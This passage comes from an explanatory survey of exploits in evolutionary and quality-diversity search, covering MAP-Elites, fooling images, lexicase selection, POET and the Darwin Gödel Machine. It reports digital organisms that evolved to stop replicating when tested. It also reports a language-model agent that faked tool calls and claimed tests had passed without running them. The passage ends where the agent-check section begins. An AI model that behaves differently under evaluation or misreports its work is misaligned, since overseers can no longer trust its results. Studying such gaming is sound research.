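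An exploit that works with any gait might take over even a grid of this size. Under the assumptions of the small example, it would fill 13,000 cells in about 2.6 million tests. Filling them would probably take longer in practice, because offspring mostly land near their parents' cells, but the run had 40 million tests.

One cell of the grid required the robot to walk without its feet touching the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers assumed this was impossible. The search produced a robot that flips over and walks on its elbows. The descriptor ignored the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip didn't count. Walking on its elbows might be a good gait for a robot with broken feet, but a designer who wanted the robot to move without its legs would call it an exploit.

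A descriptor is also a measurement, and a candidate can reach a cell by exploiting a flaw in that measurement. MAP-Elites accepts any candidate into an empty cell, however low its score. If no ordinary candidate can reach a cell, the first candidate to get there by exploiting a flaw will therefore fill it.

Cully and Mouret (2013) observed this in practice in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*. They adapted novelty search with local competition to find a set of simple gaits that would take a six-legged robot to any nearby point. The descriptor was the robot's position after three seconds, and the score was how well its body lined up with its path. Over 40 simulated runs of a million tests each, the typical set of gaits covered the main target area with average gaps of about 2 cm and alignment errors below 1.7 degrees. They also evolved a gait separately for each of 100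 target points, using the same total number of tests. When they kept the gait that ended nearest each target, the gaps were about 3 cm and the errors exceeded 15 degrees. When they kept the best-aligned gait near each target, the errors were about half a degree lower than with the adapted novelty search, but the gaps were more than 4 cm.

The method did worse far from the starting point and directly to the robot's sides, which the controller could hardly reach. Most of the gaits it found there relied on inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements a real robot could not. These gaits had little competition in those places, and they did not displace the good gaits elsewhere. Anyone who used the whole set would still need to know which parts were unreliable.

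For the real robot, Cully and Mouret tested one gait on it every 50 generations and trained a model to predict how far simulation and reality would differ for the others. The algorithm replaced gaits that had large predicted differences with more reliable ones, regardless of alignment scores. A typical run produced 375 gaits with 60 real tests in about two and a half hours. The team tested 30 gaits from each of five runs, and the median gait ended 13.5 cm from its predicted position. They estimate that a typical set contains 100 to 150 usable gaits.

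### Choosing the descriptor

In most of this research, designers choose the descriptor by hand. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) calls the choice crucial because it determines which candidates count as new.

*Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015) compares several algorithms on a purpose-built benchmark. The results depended on how well the descriptor was aligned with the score, meaning how much searching for variety in the descriptor also leads toward high scores. In a maze, for example, the finishing position is well aligned, since a search that covers every position will eventually reach the goal. The direction a robot faces is much less aligned. *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* adds that a descriptor can raise quality as well as variety by helping the search get past deceptive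 dead ends, though an unaligned descriptor may give little of this help.

An exploit can still replace an intended solution when the descriptor is aligned with the score. Suppose the designer of the jumping contest used the score itself as the descriptor, in intervals of ten points. The jumper at 25 and the pole at 70 would be in different cells, but a shorter pole that scored 29 would replace the jumper. The descriptor has to separate candidates by how they get their points, as the record of turning over did in the first grid.

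A designer who can't foresee the exploit could record many measurements of behavior. When Cully and colleagues drew six descriptors at random from 63 possible measurements of the robot, it still recovered from damage about as well as with hand-chosen descriptors. This suggests that the choice of descriptors may matter less than it seems, at least for regaining speed, but it doesn't show whether random descriptors would separate an exploit from a proper gait. Each added measurement also multiplies the number of cells in the grid, so ten measurements with five levels each give almost ten million cells.

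Learned descriptors avoid both choosing descriptors by hand and using a fixed grid. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) evolve two opposing sides in turn, such as soft robots that wrestle. They pass frames from a video of each contest through an existing vision network, which turns them into a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. They found this descriptor effective in both games where they tried it. Since a jump looks different from a fall, the descriptor might separate jumpers from poles even if nobody had anticipated poles. It wouldn't help with Feldt's braking programs if the overflow wasn't visible in the video.

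The archive of Anne and colleagues has a limited number of cells, each with a centre, and a candidate belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. If a new behaviour is farther from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it becomes the centre of a new cell, and the algorithm removes one of those two centres along with its cell. The candidate in the removed cell loses its place, whatever its score. This uses the limited space well but protects candidates less than a fixed grid does. If the search kept producing poles that fell in very unusual ways, their new cells could displace a jumper that no pole in its own cell had outscored.

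### An archive full of fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures. The evaluator was a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs. For each image, it gave a confidence for each of 1,000 classes, such as starfish or baseball. The archive had one cell for each class, and an image's score in that cell was the network's confidence in the class. A new image replaced the current image in every cell where it scored higher.

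The team tried two ways of storing images. In the direct encoding, the genome listed the colour of every pixel. In the patterned encoding, a small network took a pixel's position and returned its colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. The team had good reason to hope the patterned encoding would produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to breed pictures of familiar objects by selecting the ones they liked, and the evaluator's labels for these pictures often matched people's.

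The search instead produced images that people could not recognise but that the network classified with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search on a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Evaluator | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
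| Photographs, 1,000 classes | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The search found high-confidence images for most of the 1,000 classes when it used the patterned encoding. Even with the direct encoding, which produces images that look like television static, it reached at least 99% confidence in 45 classes.

The archive was full of exploits but also very diverse. Images for unrelated classes looked nothing alike, though related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, often had similar images. Many images contained some feature of their class. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. People could recognise some of the images if they already knew the label.

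The cells did not protect recognisable images, because the same network both classified and scored each image. If a recognisable starfish scored 95% and a meaningless pattern scored 99%, the starfish cell kept the pattern. Each class had its own exploits, so the archive could fill with them even if no single exploit worked for every class. Nguyen and colleagues remark, without showing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, so the archive did not affect whether the search found exploits, though it did save computing time.

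"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that the fault lies in the way image classifiers divide the space of possible images into classes. The region a network assigns to starfish may be far larger than the part that contains real photographs of starfish, so a search that only needs to go deep into the region will usually end up away from those photographs. Similarly, in the case of the spinning robots, the unexpected behaviour occupied far more of the search space than the textbook behaviour.

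Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix the evaluators. They put the fooling images into an extra class, retrained the digit network and ran the search again. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, yet each new network still gave 99.99% confidence to new unrecognisable images.

Retraining worked better for the photograph network. With 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class. It had learned to detect images made with the patterned encoding in general, so it would have rejected many intended solutions along with the exploits.

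Averaging the confidence of three networks helped only partly. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. Some exploits evidently worked on several networks. In a separate test, about a fifth of the images evolved against one network got the same label from a network with a different design.

### Lucky scores

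An archive also has trouble when a candidate's score varies between tests. In an ordinary population, a candidate with one lucky score soon disappears unless its offspring also score well, but in a standard grid it keeps its cell until another candidate beats the recorded score.

Suppose that jumpers in one cell have a true score of 25 and that each test adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 100 such jumpers have been tested, the best recorded score will be about 37.5. A jumper with a true score of 30 then has only about a 7% chance of winning the cell in one test. After 1,000 jumpers, the record is about 41 and the chance is just over 1%.

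An unreliable exploit benefits even more. A creature might score 5 in most tests but trigger a fault that gives it 70 in one test out of 100. Its average is less than 6, but one lucky test is enough to take a cell from a jumper that reliably scores 25.

Averaging over 25 tests per candidate solves most of the problem in both examples. The random variation shrinks to 1 point, so the record after 100 jumpers is only about 27.5, and the better jumper wins the cell more than 99% of the time. The unreliable exploit would have to trigger its fault in at least eight of the 25 tests to beat 25 points, which is extremely unlikely. But the search can then test only one twenty-fifth as many candidates. Retesting only candidates that appear to beat a holder, along with the holder itself, would take fewer tests. Repeated tests don't help against an exploit that works every time.

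In a contest between two candidates, the score also depends on the opponent, so a high scorer may have faced a weak one. Anne and colleagues keep a separate archive for each opponent. After each generation, they choose a varied group of winners and test each one against every opponent from that generation. This shows which winners can beat only one opponent, but it wouldn't expose a fault that helps a candidate against all of them.

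### Looking through the archive

A person who looks through an archive can choose a candidate without relying on the score. In the first jumping grid, the designer would need to watch only seven creatures to find the jumper. But at five seconds each, viewing 1,000 images takes about 83 minutes, and viewing 13,000 gaits takes about 18 hours. The designer could divide the gaits into 100 regions and watch one from each in about eight minutes. If only one gait in a region of 130 is the intended solution, though, the sample has less than a 1% chance of including it.

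Results vary even between similar methods. The innovation engine, described by Lehman and colleagues, also evolves images toward many classes at once, using a neural network to score them. Many of its images were recognisable to people as well as to the network. Its creators entered a selection in a competitive student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where it was among the 35.5% of submissions that the jury accepted and the 21.3% that won an award. However, the jury judged the images as art, so its decisions don't show whether the images looked like their classes.

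People can also notice possibilities that nobody thought to score. Kenneth Stanley was using Picbreeder to breed variations of a picture that looked like an alien face. In one of them, he saw that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car, and he soon bred a recognisable car from it. A search for cars would probably have discarded the alien face early. This gave Stanley the idea for novelty search.

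A person can choose only from what the archive has kept, and in the second jumping grid, faulty creatures have replaced the jumper. Cully and colleagues note that keeping more than one candidate per cell could help, but they kept only one to limit computation. Even ten places per cell would eventually fill with faulty creatures. Saving a copy of the whole grid at intervals would be more reliable, since the copies from before the fault appeared would still contain the jumper. For the six-legged robot, a complete copy would take less than half a megabyte, because each of the 13,000 gaits is a list of 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values.

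## Selecting on separate tests instead of a total score

An archive protects a jumper from a pole only if the descriptor separates them. When candidates take several tests, the search can instead separate them by their results on each test. Most selection methods add these results together, and the total doesn't show which tests the points came from. A candidate that exploits a flaw in one test can then outscore one that works as intended on all of them.

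Suppose the jumping contest has four tests, each on a different floor, and the pole can kick itself over only on the hard floor.

| Creature | Hard floor | Soft floor | Sloping floor | Slippery floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somersaulting pole (exploit) | 70 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 73 |
| Spring-legged jumper | 25 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 61 |
| Stiff-legged hopper | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 38 |

The pole earns 70 of its 73 points on one floor. If these three creatures compete in pairwise tournaments on total score, the pole is chosen as a parent 56% of the time, the jumper 33% and the hopper 11%.

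### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, picks parents without using a total. To pick one parent, the computer goes through these steps:

1. Shuffle the tests, and start with the whole population.
2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first test.
3. From those, keep only the candidates with the best result on the next test, and so on.
4. Stop when one candidate is left, which becomes the parent. If the tests run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

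The computer shuffles the tests again for every parent. No two creatures in the table tie on any floor, so the first test always decides which one is chosen. The pole is chosen only when the hard floor comes first, which happens 25% of the time. The jumper is chosen when the soft or the sloping floor comes first (50%), and the hopper is chosen the remaining 25% of the time. The pole's share would still be 25% if it scored ten billion on the hard floor. If there were 100 floors and the pole could topple on only one of them, it would supply 1% of the parents.

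More copies of the pole don't raise this share, because identical poles tie on every floor and split the same quarter of the selections. A taller pole can displace other poles on the hard floor but gains no selections on the other floors. If a pole evolved that could also topple on the soft floor, it would take another quarter from the jumper.

Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, recommend lexicase selection for problems where a solution must do as well as possible on every test. A program that cheats on one test and fails the others doesn't count as a solution. In one experiment, they tried to evolve circuits that multiply two three-bit numbers. All 100 runs with lexicase selection succeeded, while every run with tournament selection failed, at all five tournament sizes tested.

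They also evolved programs to compute the factorials of the numbers 1 to 10. The correct answers range from 1 to 3,628,800, so errors on the largest inputs can dominate the total. Lexicase selection avoids this problem because it compares programs on one test at a time, and it succeeded in 51 of 100 runs. For tournament selection, they rescaled every error to between 0 and 1. Many of those runs filled up with programs that returned their input unchanged, which is correct for 1 and 2 and scored at least as well as most random programs.

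Lexicase selection can still neglect a good candidate. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, prove that every parent lexicase selection picks has the best result in the population on at least one test. In their example of five programs and four tests, one program ties for the lowest average error but can never become a parent. It shares the best result on one test, but any test that comes next eliminates it. A program with a higher average error becomes the parent a third of the time. A jumper that came second on all four floors would also never become a parent, even if each winner was an exploit that worked on only one floor.

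The number of tests matters too. With only two tests, at most two kinds of result can win. If there are as many tests as selections, say 100 of each, then in about 37% of generations a given test doesn't come first in any selection, and a jumper that was best on only that test could easily disappear.

When scores are continuous, exact ties are rare, so the first test usually decides which candidate is selected. La Cava and colleagues therefore study epsilon-lexicase selection, a variant that also keeps candidates within a margin of the best result. They set the margin for each test from the typical spread of its scores. On the hard floor, the margin would be 15 points, and the pole leads by 45, so the pole would still win there.

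A search that selects parents on separate tests can still use a total score to choose its final result. In their experiments, La Cava and colleagues selected parents on separate tests but returned the program with the lowest average error. By that rule, the pole would still win the contest on four floors.

### When an exploit passes every test

The evolved patch that made a sorting program return an empty list passed every test for order. The table compares a similar program with two others on four invented tests that each check whether the output is in order.

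| Program | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list (exploit) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 |
| Half-finished sorter | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| Original faulty program | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 |

The empty-list program remains after every test, whatever the order, and list 3 or list 4 eliminates any other programs that are left, so lexicase selection always picks it. With exact copying, one such program fills a population of 100 in one generation, whereas pairwise tournaments would take about nine.

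One more test can prevent this. Suppose a fifth test checks that the output has as many numbers as the input, and only the empty-list program fails it. The half-finished sorter then becomes a parent whenever the fifth test comes before both list 3 and list 4, which happens a third of the time. That probability stays the same however many copies of the exploit there are. With total scores, the exploit would still win, passing four tests to the sorter's three, and tournaments would let it take over.

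### Hyperselection

*The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2016) uses "hyperselection" to mean that one candidate receives a large share of a generation's parent selections. The authors had seen single programs receive more than 90% of selections under lexicase selection. With tournaments of seven programs in a population of 1,000, the best program receives about 0.7% on average.

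To measure how often this happens, they ran both methods 100 times on each of nine programming exercises, such as replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks. On seven of the nine, lexicase selection gave a single program 10% or more of the selections at least once every 25 generations. On the exercise with the highest rate, this happened about once every four generations. Tournament selection never gave any program as much as 5%.

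Successful runs often had more hyperselection than unsuccessful ones. On one exercise, programs that received at least 10% of the selections appeared over ten times as often in the successful runs. Hyperselection might help runs succeed, but a program close to a full solution would also tend to be best on many tests at once, and so be selected often.

The team tested this with a capped version. In each generation, it ran lexicase selection 2,000 times, ranked the programs by how often they won, and then chose the parents in tournaments of seven based on that ranking. No program reached 5% of the selections in this version.

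| Method | Successful runs out of 900 |
|---|---|
| Lexicase selection | 296 |
| Capped version | 333 |
| Tournaments on total error | 86 |

The capped version's success rate didn't differ significantly from that of ordinary lexicase selection on any exercise, and its populations were about as diverse. So hyperselection was neither necessary for success nor clearly harmful. But these exercises didn't involve a known exploit. If only one program passed every test, it would still take over all 1,000 places with the cap, in four or five generations instead of one.

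Populations can recover diversity after ordinary hyperselection. In *Effects of Lexicase and Tournament Selection on Diversity Recovery and Maintenance*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016) restarted runs from 12 saved populations and measured diversity as the percentage of distinct error patterns. For two populations that began below 15% diversity on the line-break exercise, lexicase selection raised the median above 50% within eight generations, while tournament selection rarely raised it at all. Recovery after a sudden crash was slower and less consistent.

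This recovery requires different programs to be best on different tests. Once copies of a perfect-scoring exploit fill the population, offspring that fail even one test are never selected, so new patterns of errors can't spread.

### Splitting one score into many

A designer can use lexicase selection even on a task with only one score by splitting that score into parts. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) tested this on two deceptive problems without rewarding diversity directly.

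The first was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The score was the number of squares visited before the first broken rule. A tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one, so improving a high-scoring tour may not lead to a solution. The team divided the board into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the visited squares in each. With four regions, a tour had four scores of up to 16 each.

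The second was a maze with dead ends, like the one Lehman and Stanley used. A robot earned reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, and the team added up the reward separately for each region of the maze. In another version, they split the reward by time, for example into the four quarters of a test.

They ran each method ten times and compared it with MAP-Elites, using the final position as the descriptor. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites. In the maze, every method reached the goal except lexicase selection with the undivided score, and the split versions got there faster than MAP-Elites. Splitting by time worked about as well as splitting by place.

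Boldi and colleagues also recorded the best candidate found for each final position. On both problems, these candidates' scores had a higher sum under lexicase selection than under MAP-Elites, even though MAP-Elites is designed to build such a collection. Results were less consistent in a maze that rewarded only saving energy, where exploration depended on how the team split the score.

The study did not include novelty search. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (Jundt and Helmuth, 2019) compared it with lexicase selection on programming problems. Novelty search had very little success, and a combination of the two methods significantly outperformed either alone.

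Splitting a score could protect a jumper even if the designer hadn't foreseen the exploit. If the jumping test were scored separately in four time slices, a jumper that left the ground early could be best in the first slice, before the pole's foot had swung up. The motionless tower from Krcah's first runs would defeat this approach, because its centre of gravity is high in every slice.

### Eight test landscapes

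Most benchmark problems mix several difficulties, so it is hard to tell why a method fails on them. *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria, 2022) presents eight artificial landscapes designed to separate these difficulties. A candidate is a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100, called genes, and each landscape has its own rule for which genes earn points. Four landscapes have smooth slopes. The other four add valleys to these, where a gene must get worse before it can get better.

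The team ran each method 50 times on each landscape, with 512 candidates and 50,000 generations. Tournaments had eight entrants, and lexicase selection treated the points from each gene as a separate test. The table ranks four of the methods, and "sharing" in it means fitness sharing based on the points each gene earns.

| Which genes earn points | What the landscape isolates | Ranking, best first |
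|---|---|---|
| All of them | Plain hill-climbing | Tournament, lexicase, sharing, novelty |
| Those from the start of the list until one is higher than the gene before it | Climbing one narrow path in order | Tournament, lexicase, sharing, novelty |
| Only the highest | Reaching and keeping many peaks at once | Lexicase, sharing, tournament (always one peak), novelty (none) |
| The highest and those after it, until one is higher than the gene before it | Following many paths to find the longest | Lexicase, then the other three |
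| All, with valleys | Crossing valleys | Sharing, then tournament and novelty, then lexicase |
| Ordered from the start, with valleys | Crossing valleys along one path | Populations generally stalled |
| Only the highest, with valleys | Crossing valleys toward many peaks | Only sharing reached a peak |
| The highest and those after it, with valleys | Crossing valleys while following many paths | Populations generally stalled |

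On the landscape with many paths, the paths look alike at first, but only the one that starts at the first gene leads to the highest peak. A tournament population soon converges on a single path, which has about a 1% chance of being the right one. Lexicase selection kept individuals on many paths and consistently reached high scores, though no method reached the highest peak.

Valleys are a problem for lexicase selection because a candidate inside a valley is rarely the best on any test. Hernandez and colleagues state in their abstract that lexicase selection did worse than random selection there, but their statistical test showed no significant difference. Lexicase selection would therefore rarely select a creature with half a spring leg, unless it was the best on some floor.

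None of the landscapes contains an exploit, since the score defines success. The landscape where only the highest gene counts is closest to the jumper and the pole, because a population has to keep candidates that score points in different ways. Lexicase selection did well there, but the peaks were all equally high and no candidate could be best on every test.

### Pareto selection

Pareto selection also keeps several scores separate. It follows the same rule that multi-objective methods use to combine score with novelty, but works with any number of objectives. One candidate beats, or dominates, another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that nothing dominates form the first front. Those dominated only by members of the first front form the second, and so on. An objective can be a test result or another measure, such as a program's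 size or how well a robot's behaviour is likely to transfer from simulation to reality.

No creature in the table of floors dominates another, so all three are in the first front. The pole stays in that front as long as it has the highest score on the hard floor, because a candidate that dominated it would have to score at least as high there. But an extreme score on one floor doesn't make the pole dominate the jumper, which scores higher on the other three.

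NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, ranks candidates in earlier fronts higher and breaks ties within a front by crowding distance, which measures how isolated a candidate's scores are. A candidate with the highest score in its front on any objective gets an infinite crowding distance. The pole therefore ranks above members of its front with finite distances, but the jumper and the hopper also have infinite distances because each is best on at least one floor.

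Pareto selection becomes less useful as the number of tests grows. If two candidates have independent random scores, the probability that one dominates the other is 1/8 on four tests but only about 1 in 10³⁰ on 100 tests. Nearly every candidate then belongs to the first front. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares lexicase selection with the tournaments used in NSGA-II for fitting formulas to data. Lexicase selection did better on 13 datasets and worse on 5.

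An extreme candidate can crowd out the others without dominating them, because its copies don't dominate each other and can all stay in the first front. Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, where they used NSGA-II to evolve formulas that were both accurate and small. Small formulas soon filled most of a population of 500. Those with a single component, such as one variable, kept more than 30% of the places, although they rarely produced accurate offspring.

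Liu and colleagues therefore limited the number of formulas of each size, with higher limits for sizes whose offspring were often more accurate than the median. On ten datasets, this version matched or beat seven other methods in almost all comparisons. The limits would not restrain an exploit that inflated the accuracy score, because its offspring would count as accurate and raise the limit for formulas of that size.

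## Open-ended evolution and self-modifying agents

The methods so far all assume that the designer has a task in mind and that it doesn't change during a run. Researchers in open-ended evolution drop one or both assumptions. They want systems that keep producing new forms for as long as they run, as life on Earth has done. Hughes and colleagues, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), call a system open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both novel and learnable. Random noise doesn't meet this definition because an observer can't learn anything from it.

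Some of these systems have no fitness function. In Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves in shared computer memory, and those that copy themselves more successfully leave more descendants. Tierra began with a single hand-written program. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes how parasites evolved from it, followed by hyper-parasites that preyed on the parasites.

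An exploit violates somebody's intention, which usually enters an open-ended system when an experimenter adds a rule or a measurement. Tierra has no intended task, so its parasites aren't exploits, though they may resemble them. They also can't take over as the somersaulting pole does, because they depend on the hosts they would displace.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms cope with a high mutation rate. The organisms could evolve to withstand harmful mutations, but they could also evolve to perform computational tasks, which let them run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study only the first, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate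 test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Replication rates stayed level for a while, then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

He changed the test environment to supply the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the rates still rose, because the organisms now used the randomness to perform tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. If mutation produces ten such organisms, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%, and its descendants can then outgrow the rest.

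Ofria's second fix worked. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. The system now measured organisms in the environment where their speed mattered, instead of in a separate test.

The organisms in this experiment evolved an exploit even though nobody was maximising a score, since a pass-or-fail test can be as flawed as a score. Greater diversity would not have helped, because every lineage faced the same test and a more varied population might have found a way past it sooner.

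### Opponents and environments that change

If the environment changes along with the agents, a dominant strategy may stop working. Whether this removes an exploit depends on where the flaw is.

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board. According to Lehman and colleagues, one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

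Those opponents couldn't adapt. If they had been evolving too, a program that stored only the occupied squares would have survived the distant move, and selection would have favoured it. Evolving opponents could have removed this flaw because it was in the opponents themselves, but they could not have removed a flaw in the program that declared the winner.

Changing the tests doesn't guarantee progress either. *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* describes how solvers and test cases that evolve together can oscillate, with each population in turn doing well against the other. A bad strategy can then disappear when the tests expose it and return when the tests change. The paper also studies resource sharing, which gives solvers more credit for cases that few others can solve, to keep mediocre solutions from taking over.

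*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that varies opponents and environments together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a list of environments where the learning agent falls far short of what it could achieve. The agent then trains on the pairings with the largest estimated shortfall. A trick that works against one opponent in a few environments would soon fail in another pairing. But a fault that gives the agent a near-perfect score everywhere would leave no shortfall, so MAESTRO would not direct training against it.

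### Minimal-criterion coevolution

A minimal criterion is the least a candidate must achieve to be allowed offspring. Minimal criteria novelty search uses one as a filter, but a minimal criterion can also replace competition for a high score. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) studies it as a possible ingredient of open-endedness, since no artificial world had shown anything like the growth of complexity on Earth. Soros and Stanley had earlier proposed four necessary conditions for open-endedness and built a world called Chromaria to test them. Evolution there stagnated when one of the conditions was missing.

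*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to two populations at once, mazes and neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The search uses no behaviour descriptor or novelty archive. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them.

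Under this rule, a network that solves every maze is no more eligible to reproduce than one that solves a single maze, so a huge score gives an exploit no advantage. An exploit can still corrupt the maze population. For example, if a fault lets some networks pass through walls, they can "solve" mazes that have no route to the goal, which allows those mazes to reproduce. If the maze population is limited in size, impossible mazes could gradually displace the others, until networks that can't pass through walls are unable to solve any of them.

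Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out two other limits of the method in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve the maze better. And because the current networks must already be able to solve each new maze, difficulty can increase only by drift.

### POET against direct optimisation

POET addresses both limits by giving each environment its own agent, which continues to train there. In the team's experiments, the environments were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. A run goes like this:

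1. Start with one flat course and a random neural network to control the walker.
2. Train each network on its own course with an evolution strategy that tests 512 altered copies at each step.
3. At intervals, make mutated copies of courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for instance with wider gaps.
4. Keep a new course only if the walker from its parent course scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy. Give priority to unusual courses, and remove the oldest when there are more than 20.
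5. At intervals, try the networks from other courses on each course. If one of them does better than the resident network, a copy of it takes over.

A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the walker reached the end with at least 230 points. They took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and ran the same evolution strategy directly on each, starting from random networks. They did five runs of up to 16,000 steps on each course.

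| Course | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps down | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET scored above 230 on all five. The directly trained walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Freezing is a deceptive local optimum because a walker that crossed the obstacle would have scored far more.

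The team also trained walkers on courses that changed gradually from flat ground toward a target course, to test whether the direct runs had failed only because they began with the hardest version of the task. Each walker got as much training as POET had used along the target's whole line of ancestors. This often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two harder ones.

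Much of POET's success came from copying networks between courses. When the team switched these transfers off, POET solved no courses at the hardest level. In three runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a resident network succeeded. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle half-kneeling. A copy of it was transferred to a course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump, and the standing walker was then copied back to the flat course. After further training, it scored 349 there, against 309 for the kneeling walker with the same amount of training.

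These comparisons favour POET because the researchers picked targets that it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. Their results show that moving between changing environments can get a search out of dead ends, but POET's courses contained no known exploit.

### When every environment has the same flaw

All of POET's courses use the same simulator, walker body and scoring rule. Varied courses would help against an exploit that depends on the terrain, such as a way of bouncing off stumps of a particular height. A walker using that exploit would lose its advantage on other courses, so it would not replace the walkers already there.

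A flaw in the parts that all of POET's courses share could be exploited on any course, whatever its obstacles. Some of the jumping creatures that Karl Sims evolved, for example, threw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a fault in the simulator. POET's transfers work like migration among 20 islands that are all neighbours and have one inhabitant each, so if a walker evolved a similar trick and scored highest on every course, it could replace all the other walkers in a single round.

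The effect would depend on the exploit's score. If the exploit earned more than 300 points on every new course, POET would reject them all as too easy and stop adding environments, which a designer would probably notice. If it earned 250 on every course, new courses would keep qualifying, and the run would appear to be making excellent progress even if the courses became impossible to walk, because the scores wouldn't drop.

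Wang and colleagues suggest that a later version could evolve the reward along with the course. A flaw in one reward would then affect only the courses that used it, although a fault in the simulator would still affect every course.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves programs that rewrite their own code. The search starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent can change the tools and procedures around the language model, but the model stays fixed.

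In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. A low score doesn't exclude an agent, and agents don't compete for cells as they do in MAP-Elites.

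After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search used only 50 of the Polyglot tasks, and the best agent solved 38% of those, so part of that higher score was probably due to luck or adaptation to those particular tasks.

The search did worse without the archive, when it kept only the latest working agent. It also did worse when the original agent made all the modifications. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

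In each run, the gains also carried over to a benchmark not used for selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original. An exploit of one benchmark would be unlikely to help on the other.

### An agent that disabled its own check

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a run that did produce an exploit. When given very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without using any tool. It might report that tests had passed when it had never run them. The team asked the system to evolve agents that would stop this.

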